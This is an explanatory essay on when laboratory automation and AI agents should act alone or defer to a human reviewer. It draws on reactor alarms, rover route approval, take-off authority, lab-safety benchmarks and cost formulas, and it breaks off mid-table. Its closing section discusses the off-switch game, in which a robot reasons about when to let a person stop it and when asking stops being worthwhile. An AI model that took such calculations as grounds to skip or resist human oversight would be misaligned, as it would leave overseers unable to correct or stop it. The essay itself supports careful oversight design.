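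The laboratory then moved its operators to control rooms about a quarter of a mile from the assemblies. Geer, Koontz and colleagues concluded in *Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility* that this distance, with shielding in some cases, would protect people even in an extreme accident. In their analysis, safe operation also depended on knowledgeable staff, operating procedures and experimental plans.

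Accidents continued under remote operation, but they rarely hurt anyone. *Criticality Accidents*, a later review of unplanned chain reactions, lists nine behind heavy shielding and three in facilities far from staff, and says these precautions made injury extremely unlikely. Distance reduced the severity of accidents much more clearly than their likelihood. Researchers still use four of the Los Alamos machines, which are now at a centre in Nevada. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Going critical* says they have modern digital controls.

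The invented reactor's empty building protects people in the same way, until someone goes there in response to the alarm. A chemist who drives in to close the feed arrives 41 minutes after the alarm, when the mixture may be at its most dangerous, and has to stand next to it. She arrives too late to prevent the accident and could be injured in one that would otherwise have damaged only the room. The alarm plan should therefore state when she must stay away.

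### Approving a Mars rover's route in advance

A Mars rover can't get help from Earth in an emergency, because signals take too long to travel. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the delay as about twenty minutes each way, so a reply would take about forty minutes to arrive. A rover that meets an unexpected obstacle has to stop or steer around it by itself.

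NASA has also gradually let its rovers make some scientific choices. Software called AEGIS examines pictures that a rover takes after a drive and picks rocks for its instruments to measure, using criteria set by scientists. A poor choice wastes a measurement and a little energy. Without the software, the rover might do nothing useful until the scientists had seen the new pictures and replied.

A bad route can lead to the loss of a rover, and engineers have kept the job of approving routes for NASA's Perseverance. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover drove 210 and 246 metres on routes planned by an AI model. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the laboratory's engineers gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the same images and data that human planners use. Claude proposed waypoints, the places where the rover starts a new set of instructions.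 According to Particle.news' *NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*, a summary of the announcement, engineers then made minor edits and checked more than 500,000 variables on a simulated copy of the rover before sending the commands.

NASA says the model made the route without input from human route planners, but engineers on Earth still reviewed it and decided whether the rover should follow it. They could take as long as they liked, because a parked rover is in a safe state. NASA JPL calls the drives demonstrations, and two successes are too few to show how often the model would propose a bad route or how often the engineers would catch it.

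The invented laboratory could copy this arrangement almost exactly. The agent would propose the night's 12 runs in the afternoon, the chemist would test them against a simulation of the reactor and change what she disliked, and the equipment would handle urgent faults overnight. But the afternoon's list can't include runs that the agent chooses based on that night's results, so the chemist would have to approve a range of conditions for those.

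### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping to ask when in doubt may not be the right fallback for every automated system. Most spacecraft have a version of it called safe mode. The computer switches off whatever it doesn't need, turns the solar panels towards the Sun and an antenna towards Earth, and waits for commands.

Safe mode would ruin an orbit insertion, in which a spacecraft fires its engine at a precise time so that a planet's gravity can capture it. A craft that stopped to wait for instructions would pass the planet before they arrived. Mission controllers therefore approve the whole manoeuvre in advance and program the computer to continue through faults that would normally trigger safe mode. In December 2010, an engine fault cut short the burn that should have put the Japanese probe Akatsuki into orbit around Venus, and the probe took five years to return for another attempt.

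A nuclear power reactor has a similar problem. Stopping the chain reaction takes seconds, but the radioactive material in the core continues to produce heat, at first several per cent of full power, so the core still needs cooling. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake. A tsunami then cut off the power for cooling, and all three cores melted.

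Stopping may also be dangerous. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes the safety of the collider as a limit on the transitions between its states as well as on the states themselves. For example, the magnets in its beam dump must begin to deflect the beam during a 3-microsecond gap in the stream of particles. If they fire at the wrong moment, they spread part of the beam across the machine. Wenninger calls this the ultimate unavoidable failure and cites an estimate of about one spontaneous misfire a year, which is why absorbers are installed beside the beam.

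So a laboratory should check four conditions before it relies on a safe state:

- The equipment can get there from any point in the run within the process safety time, without passing through something worse on the way.
- The state holds without further action from the agent or the chemist, including during a power cut or a network failure.
- It lasts longer than the slowest response the laboratory plans for.
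- Sensors that don't depend on the agent confirm that the equipment has reached it.

For the invented reactor, the proposed safe state is a closed feed with the coolant and stirrer still running. Suppose a backup pump starts automatically and can keep the coolant moving for four hours. The chemist's 46 minutes fit easily within that time, as does the further hour a colleague may need if she doesn't answer. But if nobody answers until the technician arrives at seven, a fault at 1 a.m. leaves the vessel without cooling for two hours. The laboratory then needs a backup that lasts longer or a mixture that finishes reacting within four hours, or it could stop starting runs when nobody is available to respond.

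The same state fails the first condition if the stirrer has broken down. Unreacted feed may already have collected in the vessel, and closing the valve doesn't remove it. The device that closes the valve must therefore act as soon as the stirrer stops, before much feed has built up.

### Who should reject a take-off

Sometimes stopping and continuing are both dangerous, and the right choice changes within seconds. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) analyses what should happen when an engine appears to fail as an aircraft accelerates along the runway. Under the standard rule, the pilot should abort the take-off if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise continue into the air and make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide, and pull back the throttles.

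Inagaki's model includes errors by both the equipment and the pilot. The sensor may give a false alert. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, so the pilot may misjudge the situation or hesitate. Wrong and late decisions cause losses, which vary with the circumstances. Given that an alert has sounded, Inagaki compares the expected loss when the pilot has authority with the expected loss when the computer does.

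He finds that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide whether to abort a takeoff. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, the answer depends on the situation. For example, suppose V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots a second. An engine failure at 100 knots leaves ten seconds before V1, so a pilot who hesitates for two seconds can still stop safely. A failure at 136 knots leaves only one second, so a pilot who hesitates for two seconds and then aborts may run out of runway.

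Inagaki argues that a human should not always have the final authority, because people are least able to supervise a machine when they most need its help. Many designers disagree, and their case is strong where the computer is unreliable. Inagaki accepts that computers fail and that watching them for errors adds to the operators' work. He also considered keeping the pilot in charge but improving the display. An "Engine failure" alert leaves the pilot to work out whether to abort the takeoff, as they should below V1, or continue, as they should above it. A display could show "Abort" or "Go" instead. In a 1999 experiment, Inagaki and two colleagues found that moving authority between pilot and computer led to more accurate decisions than better displays alone.

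The hypothetical reactor has an alarm with the same flaw. When the alarm reads "Stirrer stopped", the chemist should restart the stirrer if only a few seconds have passed, but not if the feed has run for several minutes without stirring. At three in the morning, a message telling the chemist to leave the stirrer off would be more useful than one that only named the fault.

Inagaki's results depend on estimates of how often sensors and pilots err and how much harm each error does. Aviation has far more evidence for such estimates than a laboratory has for a new reaction. The best level of automation also depends on what one chooses to minimise. Inagaki and other colleagues simulated an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant and compared several levels of automation. The expected time to complete the task was shortest when the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it, but mental workload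 was lowest when the computer acted first and informed the operator afterwards.

### A rule for choosing

The laboratory estimates the slowest human response it is prepared to plan for, including on nights when the first person called doesn't answer. If that response would take longer than the process safety time, the equipment must act without waiting for a person. In that case, the chemist approves the automatic response before the campaign begins.

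If the automatic action leads to a safe state that will last until a person responds, the system should enter that state and then ask what to do next. If a step would leave the equipment with no such state, a person must approve the step before it starts, and the system must be able to finish it alone. Orbit insertion is one such step, and so is starting any reaction that nobody can stop once the ingredients are mixed. The system can continue while it waits for an answer only when the process safety time comfortably exceeds the slowest human response, for example when a slow leak will empty the coolant tank in two days.

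One event may need more than one of these. In the invented reactor the rule gives the following results.

| Decision | Time available | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant stops during the feed | 12 minutes, against a response of 46 | The equipment closes the feed and starts the backup pump, then asks |
| Stirrer stops during the feed | Seconds to minutes | The equipment closes the feed and keeps cooling, and the stirrer stays off until the chemist answers |
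| Run hotter than any reviewed run | No limit until the feed starts | The chemist approves the run first |
| Failed run goes into the shared waste | No limit if the mixture is stable in the vessel | The material stays where it is until the chemist approves its disposal |

Every question also needs a deadline and a default action if nobody answers. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot of an approaching collision with the ground and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot doesn't respond. This gives the pilot a veto, but silence leads to the safer action. A laboratory could use the same design for a reactor that is warming slowly, giving the chemist ten minutes to decide and closing the feed if she doesn't reply. It should not use a veto to start a hotter run, because silence would then lead to the riskier action.

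## Comparing the judgement of people and AI systems in the laboratory

A person who has time to answer may still give a worse answer than the system would have given alone. Before a laboratory requires its system to consult a person, it should compare the knowledge and observations available to each. It has to do this for each decision, because the result can differ between two requests on the same night.

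The chemist on call for the hypothetical reactor knows that the technician opened a bottle from a new supplier yesterday and that electricians will switch off the backup power on Thursday. The agent has the temperature curves of 2,000 earlier runs and can compare tonight's curve with all of them in a second. Neither has detected that the stirrer blade has come loose, because neither can see into the vessel.

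### Why the laboratory might need a person

A system might defer to a person because the person has better knowledge, has a better view of the equipment, or is responsible for the choice. Each of these reasons calls for a different remedy.

A chemist's advantage in knowledge over an AI agent can disappear. If she knows about a change of supplier, she can add it to the agent's instructions, and next year's model may have more chemical knowledge than this year's. If the agent defers to her only because she knows more, the laboratory should check periodically whether she still does.

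How much a person can observe depends on where they are. A chemist at home who receives only the agent's temperature readings has no data from the experiment that the agent lacks. A technician standing beside the reactor can see foam in the vessel, even if he can't explain it. A camera would help the chemist and might also help the agent.

Somebody has to answer for exposing the technician to the waste from a failed run, however accurate the model is. The laboratory may therefore reasonably want a person's signature even when that person's judgement is no better than the agent's, but in that case it shouldn't count the signature as a safeguard against error.

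Laboratories that confuse these reasons tend to ask the wrong person. For example, a professor's approval to restart a stirrer is of little use if someone needs to look in the vessel first.

### Recognising a hazard

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards in pictures from a robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists. The pictures show a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, and accompany 164 tasks at four levels of danger. The robot may simply carry out a harmless task, but it should check its work on a low-risk one, stop and alert a person at moderate risk, and refuse at high risk. The test therefore partly measures whether a model can judge when to defer. LabSafety Bench is an earlier and larger set of questions on laboratory safety. According to Sun and colleagues' comparison, it neither puts the model in a robot's position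 nor tests whether it refuses unsafe instructions.

The models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes. They also took an open test in which they listed the unsafe things in view, named the hazards and wrote a plan. People with relevant training did the same. The right-hand column of the table gives the best score that any model reached on each measure, and no single model achieved all of these scores.

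| Measure in LABSHIELD | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: perceiving the scene | 88.4% | 72.4% |
| Multiple choice: reasoning about hazards | 98.2% | 94.1% |
| Multiple choice: planning | 89.4% | 80.1% |
| Open test: unsafe factors found | 84.8% | 70.4% |
| Open test: listed factors that were correct | 89.6% | 46.9% |
| Open test: plans that matched the experts' plan | 85.4% | 52.4% |
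| Danger recognised in moderate- and high-risk scenes | 94.5% | 77.1% |

The multiple-choice results suggest that the models struggle mainly with perception. The gap between people and the best model is 16 points in perception but only 4 in reasoning. Sun and colleagues mapped the models' attention across each picture and found that the models focused on opaque, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent glassware, which is a problem in a chemistry laboratory. Sharper pictures helped, and close views from wrist cameras were more informative than distant ones. Moving a camera may therefore be an easier improvement than adding an approval step.

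The open test also exposed false alarms. GPT-5.2, which had the best overall safety score, found 70% of the unsafe factors, but fewer than half of the factors it listed were correct. An agent with this error rate would miss some hazards and alert the chemist to others that don't exist.

Knowing the safety rules did not guarantee that a model could apply them to a scene. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet each answered 73.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but their overall safety scores on the open test were 41.7 and 51.2, respectively. Safety performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the explicit safety constraints from the instructions, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that a model will apply constraints its instructions leave out.

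The comparison probably overstates how well human operators would perform in practice. Sun and colleagues present the human scores as an upper bound, and their annotators were not judging the pictures after being woken in the night, as an on-call operator might be. The comparison may also understate what current AI can do, since developers have released stronger models since the paper appeared in March 2026. The gap in perception could now be smaller, so a laboratory that relies on it as a reason for human review should test its own model.

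### Acting on what actually happened

Experiments seldom go exactly to plan, so each step should depend on the result of the last. *Labference* (2026) tests this kind of adjustment with a simulated robot arm and a balance. With an unknown sample already on the pan, the robot has to read the display, work out how much more is needed to reach a target weight, and add a standard weight of 10, 20, 50 or 100 grams. If the display shows 170 grams and the target is 180, it should add the 10-gram weight.

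Two of the systems were robot policies, models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Each had trained on 180 demonstrations of the task. In 50 attempts each, one policy picked the right weight 20% of the time and completed the task 16% of the time, while the other picked the right weight 18% of the time and completed the task 8% of the time. Choosing at random among the four weights would succeed 25% of the time, so there is no sign that either policy was using the reading. In the 170-gram example, one moved the 100-gram weight onto the pan and the other moved the 50-gram weight, both smoothly.

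A person supervising the robot by video would have seen the arm make a competent transfer in those failed attempts. To catch the mistake, she would have needed the reading and the target on the same screen.

A third system, in which a GPT model directed the arm, picked the right weight in all ten attempts and completed eight, with the arm dropping the weight in the other two. However, each attempt took about 30 minutes of computation and about 50 seconds of movement. The simulator stops time while the model computes, but a real reactor would keep running, and the invented reactor has only 12 minutes once its coolant fails. A system this slow could judge the next day's runs well but be no use during them. A chemist asleep at home has the same limitation.

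These are early results from the easiest version of one task. The GPT system and the robot policies were also tested on different sets of trials, so their scores are not directly comparable. The results still show why a laboratory should record what an agent chose to do separately from how well the action was carried out. A chemist may be able to correct an agent that picks the wrong feed rate, but if the agent picks the right rate and the pump slips, her approval of the request does not help, and the laboratory needs a flow sensor to detect the error.

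### Diagnosing a physical fault

The Model Hardware Standard is a specification that lets AI agents operate laboratory and factory devices through a common set of commands, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". Anthropic began developing it with the Janelia research campus in Virginia, opened it to a first group of laboratories in 2026, and published short accounts of the early pilots.

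Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech automated a routine measurement of protein concentration using a liquid handler, a robot arm and an instrument that reads the samples. Some samples foamed and caused errors. The researchers had to guide Claude, the AI model they were using, to recognise that the errors were physical failures, not software bugs, and that only a physical correction would help. Anthropic, which develops Claude, gives this as an example of why the model's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. The incident is believable because a developer has little reason to invent a failure of its own product, but one incident does not show how often such mistakes happen.

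Mistaking a physical fault for a software fault can be dangerous because the usual remedy for a software fault is to reset and try again. Suppose a reactor's stirrer stops reporting its speed. If the agent decides that the connection has dropped, it may reset the stirrer and start it. That is harmless if the stirrer never stopped, but can be dangerous if it did and unreacted feed has collected. The agent should be free to run checks that move nothing, such as reading a second sensor, but it should need permission for any test that starts a pump or motor.

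The foam example also shows how far a written record can replace a person. The standard lets users attach plain-language notes to a device, including facts that no program could discover, such as the weight of a robot arm. Someone at Genentech could presumably now add a note about foam, which would help with the next foaming sample but not with a kind of fault that nobody has described yet.

QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, had a more favourable result. The lasers in its machines must stay locked to a very precise frequency, and an AI agent working through the standard developed a controller that restores a lost lock 99.3% of the time without human help. This figure measures the controller's performance, not the agent's moment-to-moment judgement. This is probably a good way to use an agent, because people can watch while it slowly explores. The agent then writes a fixed program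 that runs quickly, which a person can inspect and test once instead of reviewing every action.

Anthropic does not report how many trials the 99.3% is based on, so it is unclear how precise the figure is. One failure in 143 trials and seven in 1,000 both give a success rate of 99.3%, but the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 4% in the first case and is probably between 0.3% and 1.4% in the second. The consequences of a failure also matter. A 99.3% success rate might not be acceptable for restoring a reactor's cooling, whereas a laser that stays unlocked mostly wastes time.

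### Interpreting results

In November 2023, a paper in *Nature* reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory guided by AI, had made more than 40 new inorganic materials. According to Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*, other researchers wrote in January 2024 that there were "systematic errors all the way through", in both the computational work and the experiments. One of them, the materials chemist Robert Palgrave, accepted that AI had made big advances, but saw a tendency to feel that it had to change everything at once.

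A laboratory of this kind can make a powder and still misidentify it. It usually identifies its product by X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter from the layers of atoms in a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks. Software then finds the structure whose calculated pattern fits best. A known compound can have almost the same pattern as a predicted new one, particularly if the two differ only in how neatly the atoms are arranged. If the software tests only the new structure, it can report a good fit and a discovery even when the powder is a known compound, whereas a specialist would check whether other structures also fit.

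Errors of this kind can be reviewed less urgently than a fault at three in the morning, because the powder stays in its jar and a specialist can examine the claim weeks later with only time lost. The exception is a result that the system acts on straight away, as the hypothetical reactor's agent does with each yield. The laboratory could let the agent act on ordinary results but have it repeat the measurement before acting on one that is much better than expected.

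### How often people are wrong

The dispute over A-Lab is also a case of human error. People designed the analysis, wrote the paper and approved it for publication, and other people with the right expertise found the faults. Having a human reviewer was not enough, because the reviewer also needed to know that particular kind of evidence.

People's knowledge can also mislead them, as it did the injured Texas Tech student, who misjudged a large sample based on his experience with small ones. Even in the favourable conditions of LABSHIELD, people missed 15% of the unsafe factors and underestimated the danger in 5.5% of the riskier scenes.

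Accident records are a poor way to compare people with machines. Investigators write about the errors that led to harm, but they rarely hear about the errors that a colleague noticed or the accidents that a chemist prevented by turning down the heat without much thought. Automated laboratories also haven't run for long enough to give a reliable accident rate. Suppose chemists doing a reaction by hand have one accident in 10,000 runs, and an automated reactor has none in its first year of 3,000 runs. That wouldn't show that the reactor is safer, because a reactor with an accident rate of one in 1,000, ten times the chemists' rate, would still have about a 5% chance of a year without accidents.

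Machines are clearly more consistent than people. The agent reads the thermometer as carefully in the twelfth run as in the first. In another pilot that Anthropic describes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington had an agent watch the curves of a DNA-copying reaction and halt it at the right moment. A person could do that too, but few could do it every night without getting distracted.

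Because a machine works consistently, it also repeats its mistakes. A chemist who misreads a unit usually spoils one run and notices during the next. If the agent's software converts a unit wrongly, all 12 of the night's runs will have the same fault, and so will the next night's. A person is therefore most useful when a method is first used, and gradually less so as the method keeps producing good results.

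For the invented reactor, the comparison might come out like this.

| Decision | What the chemist can add | What the agent can add | Whose judgement to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What the result is for, and which risks are worth taking | Gaps in the earlier data | The chemist's |
| Conditions | Hazards that haven't yet appeared in the data | A prediction from every earlier run | The agent's inside the reviewed range, the chemist's outside it |
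| Start | Little, unless she can see the equipment | The same sensor checks every time | The agent's, once the technician has checked the bottles |
| Mid-run change | Little from home | Current readings | The agent's, within limits fixed beforehand |
| Fault | The physical cause, afterwards | An early sign of trouble | Neither at first, because the equipment must act before they can |
| Restart | A look inside the vessel | A record of what went in | The chemist's, by camera or on site |
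| Disposal | Who will handle the waste, and when | A running total of the bottle's contents | The agent's for normal runs, the chemist's for failed ones |
| Result | Suspicion of a yield that is too good | The same analysis every time | The agent's for ordinary yields, the chemist's for surprising ones |

Several of these entries depend on the equipment. A camera inside the enclosure would let the chemist contribute to the decision to start, and she shouldn't approve restarts from home without one.

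### Turning test results into two numbers

To work out whether a review is worth its cost, the laboratory needs the system's error rate, *p*, and the reviewer's catch rate, *c*. The error rate is the share of the system's decisions that would be wrong if nobody reviewed them. The catch rate is the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer stops. The share of decisions that are wrong and still go ahead is then

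*p* × (1 − *c*)

Both numbers belong to one row of the authority table. An error rate averaged over hotter runs and rinses would describe neither.

To estimate *p* for hotter runs, the laboratory can have the agent propose conditions for a while without acting on them. The chemist chooses the conditions herself before she sees the agent's proposal. When the two differ in a way that matters, a second chemist or a small trial determines which choice was right. The laboratory should also check some of the cases where they agree, since both may be wrong. If 6 of 200 proposals turn out to be unsafe, the estimate of *p* is about 3%, though with so few errors the true rate could be from 1% to 6%. Even if none of the 200 were unsafe, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

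The catch rate is harder to measure because errors are rare. The chemist could review those 200 proposals and see only six bad ones, far too few to show how well she spots them. The laboratory therefore has to plant errors and set the equipment to ignore her approval of them. If she stops 30 out of 40, *c* is about 75%. If the agent makes one request for a hotter run each night, it would make 7.5 unsafe requests in a 250-night year, and she would approve about two of them.

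That estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose 25 of the 40 were visible in the request itself, such as a feed rate in the wrong units, and she caught 24. The other 15 came from physical faults, such as a thermometer that had slipped out of the liquid, and she caught 6. If four out of five real errors are physical, her catch rate in practice is

0.2 × 24/25 + 0.8 × 6/15 = 0.51

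and nearly four unsafe requests a year get through instead of two. The chemist is most likely to miss the errors that the agent misses for the same reason, since both are looking at the same false reading. It may be more effective to give her a second thermometer than to ask her to be more careful.

The laboratory should also count how often the reviewer refuses safe actions, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every unsafe one but leave the laboratory with no results.

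### Why benchmark scores are weak estimates

The overall safety score in LABSHIELD, a published test, can't replace this work because it doesn't measure the frequency of any event. It is the average of ten different measures, including how many hazards the model found and how well another AI model rated its plans. GPT-5.2's score of 53.7 therefore doesn't mean that it is wrong 46% of the time.

The judging model's ratings are generous. It gave GPT-4o's plans 78.4 out of 100, but only 32.9% of them agreed with the experts' plan. The human participants' plans scored 88.4, and 85.4% agreed with the experts' plan. Sun and colleagues kept both measures because AI judges tend to be too optimistic. The stricter measure may somewhat understate the models' performance, since there can be more than one safe plan, but a laboratory that used one AI model to mark another's work would probably underestimate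 *p*.

Even when a score measures how often a model makes an error, it depends on how many dangerous cases the test contains. The best model underestimated the danger in 22.9% of the riskier scenes. At that rate, it would underestimate a danger about once in 44 requests in a laboratory where one request in ten is that risky, but only about once in 440 where one in 100 is.

Benchmarks are even less informative about *c*. People recognised the danger in 94.5% of the riskier scenes in LABSHIELD, but they judged those scenes without seeing an agent's recommendation. A reviewer sees the recommendation first, and people tend to go along with what a machine recommends (automation bias). But she may also know things about the equipment that no annotator could learn from a picture. Her catch rate could therefore be above or below 94.5%, and only a test with her own screen and agent can measure it.

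The scores are still useful for ruling systems out. If a model can't find the glassware in a clear photograph, the laboratory can decide without trials that the model shouldn't restart a reactor. A good score only justifies starting the trials. Until they are finished, the laboratory can plan with the worst error rate consistent with its evidence and a catch rate of at most 90%, the highest that the British regulator's guidance allows for an ordinary response to an alarm.

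## Calculating whether a person's review is worth its cost

A reviewer may catch most errors and still cost more than the harm she prevents. A laboratory can check this by comparing the expected cost of a decision with and without her review.

If the system acts alone, the expected harm is p_m × L, where p_m is the chance that the decision leads to harm and L is the loss if it does. A review lowers the chance of harm to p_h but has costs of its own. It takes the reviewer's time and holds up the equipment, which costs c (a sum of money here, not the catch rate of the earlier formula). The reviewer also wrongly refuses a share f of the good runs, and each refusal loses the run's scientific value, V. Finally, something may go wrong while the system waits for an answer, which adds an expected harm of w. The total with a review is

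p_h L + c + fV + w

Deferring is worthwhile if this is less than p_m L, in other words if

(p_m − p_h) L > c + fV + w

The left side is the harm the review prevents, and the right side is the review's cost. A more exact version would multiply fV by the share of runs that are good, but that share is usually close to 1.

The chance of harm, p_m, is lower than the error rate a laboratory measures in trials, because most wrong decisions don't cause an accident. The laboratory calculates p_m by multiplying the error rate by the chance that an error causes harm.

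### Twelve runs in the invented reactor

Suppose all 12 runs on the first night of a new campaign are hotter than any a person has reviewed. In trials, 3% of the agent's proposals for such runs were unsafe, and the chemist estimates that one unsafe run in 15 would end in an accident. This makes p_m 0.03/15, or 1 in 500, which is deliberately pessimistic. An accident would hurt nobody, but it would wreck the equipment and close the room for weeks, costing $200,000.

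The chemist would catch 80% of the dangerous runs, so p_h is 1 in 2,500. Each review costs $125 for her time and the idle reactor. If she never refuses a good run and waiting is harmless, f and w are zero, and the harm that one review prevents is

(0.002 − 0.0004) × $200,000 = $320

After paying $125 for the review, the laboratory gains $195 a run. The review would break even if an accident cost $125/0.0016 = $78,125, so it wouldn't be worth paying for if the worst likely outcome were a broken vessel.

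Approving all 12 runs separately gains 12 × $195 = $2,340. The chemist could instead approve an operating envelope for the whole night. This costs only $75, because she does it once, in the afternoon, while no equipment is waiting for her. She can't take account of results that come in overnight, so assume that the envelope removes 70% of the risk instead of 80%. The gain is then

12 × 0.002 × 0.7 × $200,000 − $75 = $3,285

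The envelope prevents slightly less harm than the chemist's review at a twentieth of the cost. With it in place, the remaining expected harm is $120 a run. If the chemist also reviewed each run and caught 80% of what remained, she would prevent $96 of harm for $125, so adding her review isn't worth the cost.

Now suppose that reviewers refuse 2% of good runs, each worth $2,000. This adds $40 to the cost of every run.

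| Arrangement for the night | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Net gain | Net gain with 2% of good runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each run | $3,840 | $1,500 | $2,340 | $1,860 |
| Approve the envelope once | $3,360 | $75 | $3,285 | $2,805 |

An envelope is less precise than a chemist looking at one run, so it may well exclude more good runs than she would. It could exclude almost 6% of good runs before separate approvals became the better choice. If a chemist who approves runs separately refused about one good run in ten, the laboratory would do as well with no review.

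Waiting is usually harmless before a run starts, but not always during one. If the system pauses with half the feed in the vessel, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the cooling fails before the chemist answers, w is $200, which is more than the $195 gained from the review.

### What a run is worth

V is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. One way is to treat it as the value of information, meaning how much better the laboratory's later decisions will be, on average, because it has the result:

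V = expected value of the best choice made after seeing the result − expected value of the best choice made without it

In the example of the invented reactor, the laboratory must later decide which conditions to pass on for larger-scale production. Suppose a proposed run would test new conditions that have a 10% chance of saving $20,000 and a 90% chance of being worse than the present ones. Adopting them untested would lose $10,000 if they were worse, so without the run the laboratory would keep its present conditions and gain nothing. If the run were perfectly reliable, the laboratory would switch only when the new conditions were better, for an expected gain of 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000.

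Measurements are rarely that reliable. If the run recognises better conditions only 80% of the time, and makes worse conditions look better 5% of the time, its value falls to

0.1 × 0.8 × $20,000 − 0.9 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $1,150

The laboratory should also subtract the cost of materials. Under this method, a run whose result couldn't change any decision has no value, however interesting it might be, which is a weakness for basic research. Researchers in that setting may only be able to set a lower limit on a result's value, such as what they would pay another laboratory to obtain it.

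The values of separate runs don't simply add up either. If the agent proposes three nearly identical runs, the chemist learns little from the second and third, so the laboratory loses little by refusing them. And if the agent can repeat a refused request the next day with a better explanation, the laboratory loses a day and not the whole of V. But runs far from anything already tried often have both the highest V and the highest p_m, so the runs that most need a review are often also the ones where a wrong refusal loses the most.

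### Earlier versions of the calculation

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate it for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier should decline to answer when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* gives a simple example for two categories.

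That paper (2020) sets the penalty for rejecting a case at a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the classifier should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) adds that the penalty for rejecting must be less than half the penalty for an error, because otherwise guessing at random between the two categories would have a lower average penalty.

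Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, whatever happens to the case afterwards. The deferral rule reduces to it if the reviewer is perfect, never refuses a good run and causes no harm through delay. The system should then ask whenever p_m is greater than c/L, which is 1 in 1,600 for the invented reactor. Reviewer errors raise the risk at which asking becomes worthwhile. The threshold rises to 1 in 1,280 if the chemist catches only 80% of dangerous runs, and to about 1 in 970 if she also refuses 2% of good ones.

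*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) applies expected value to a closely related choice, whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion depends on how likely a failure is, how likely the person and the machine are each to miss one or raise a false alarm, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a missed fault costs $20,000 and a false alarm wastes a $2,000 run. The person misses 20% of faults and raises false alarms in 2% of normal runs, while the machine misses 5% and raises false alarms in 10%.

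| How often a fault occurs | Expected cost per run, person | Expected cost per run, machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | $80 | $208 |
| 1 run in 10 | $436 | $280 |

The person is the better choice when faults are rare, because most of the machine's alarms are then false. When faults are common, the machine's better detection matters more. A laboratory that makes its equipment more reliable may therefore need to reconsider who monitors it, even if the person and the software haven't changed. The deferral rule uses the same inputs to compare a machine alone with a machine and a reviewer, and also counts the losses from asking and waiting.

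### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a robot has a reason to let a person stop it. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If it switches itself off, the value is zero. If it waits for a perfect judge, who allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Asking is therefore worth 5 more than acting at once, even though the robot was right to think the action was probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem that free information, in this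 case the judge's answer, can't make a decision worse on average.

Judges make mistakes, however. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the expected value of waiting is

9(1 − e) − 5e = 9 − 14e

This equals 4 when e is 5/14, so asking her stops being an advantage when she errs about 36% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

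The kind of mistake a judge makes matters as well as the number of mistakes. A judge who approves everything leaves the expected value at 4, so her review is useless but harmless unless her time costs something. If she instead stops every bad action but blocks more than 56% of the good ones, the outcome is worse than if the robot had never asked. Review also makes the outcome worse in a laboratory when fV exceeds the harm the review prevents.

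Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a "noisily rational" person, who makes mistakes less often when more is at stake. If she blocks 27% of good actions but lets through fewer than 1% of bad ones, waiting is still worth about 6.5. A chemist woken at three in the morning may not fit this model, since tiredness can spoil important decisions as easily as trivial ones.

### Objections to the model

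The deferral rule includes c and w because asking a person is never free. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the game's main conclusions depend on free human feedback. In the example above, consulting even a perfect judge is a mistake if it costs more than 5.

Garber and colleagues raise a more serious problem: the person may lack information that the machine has. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a person's computer. Only the person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant has information about whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely.

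| Operating system | Value of running older code | Value of running newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

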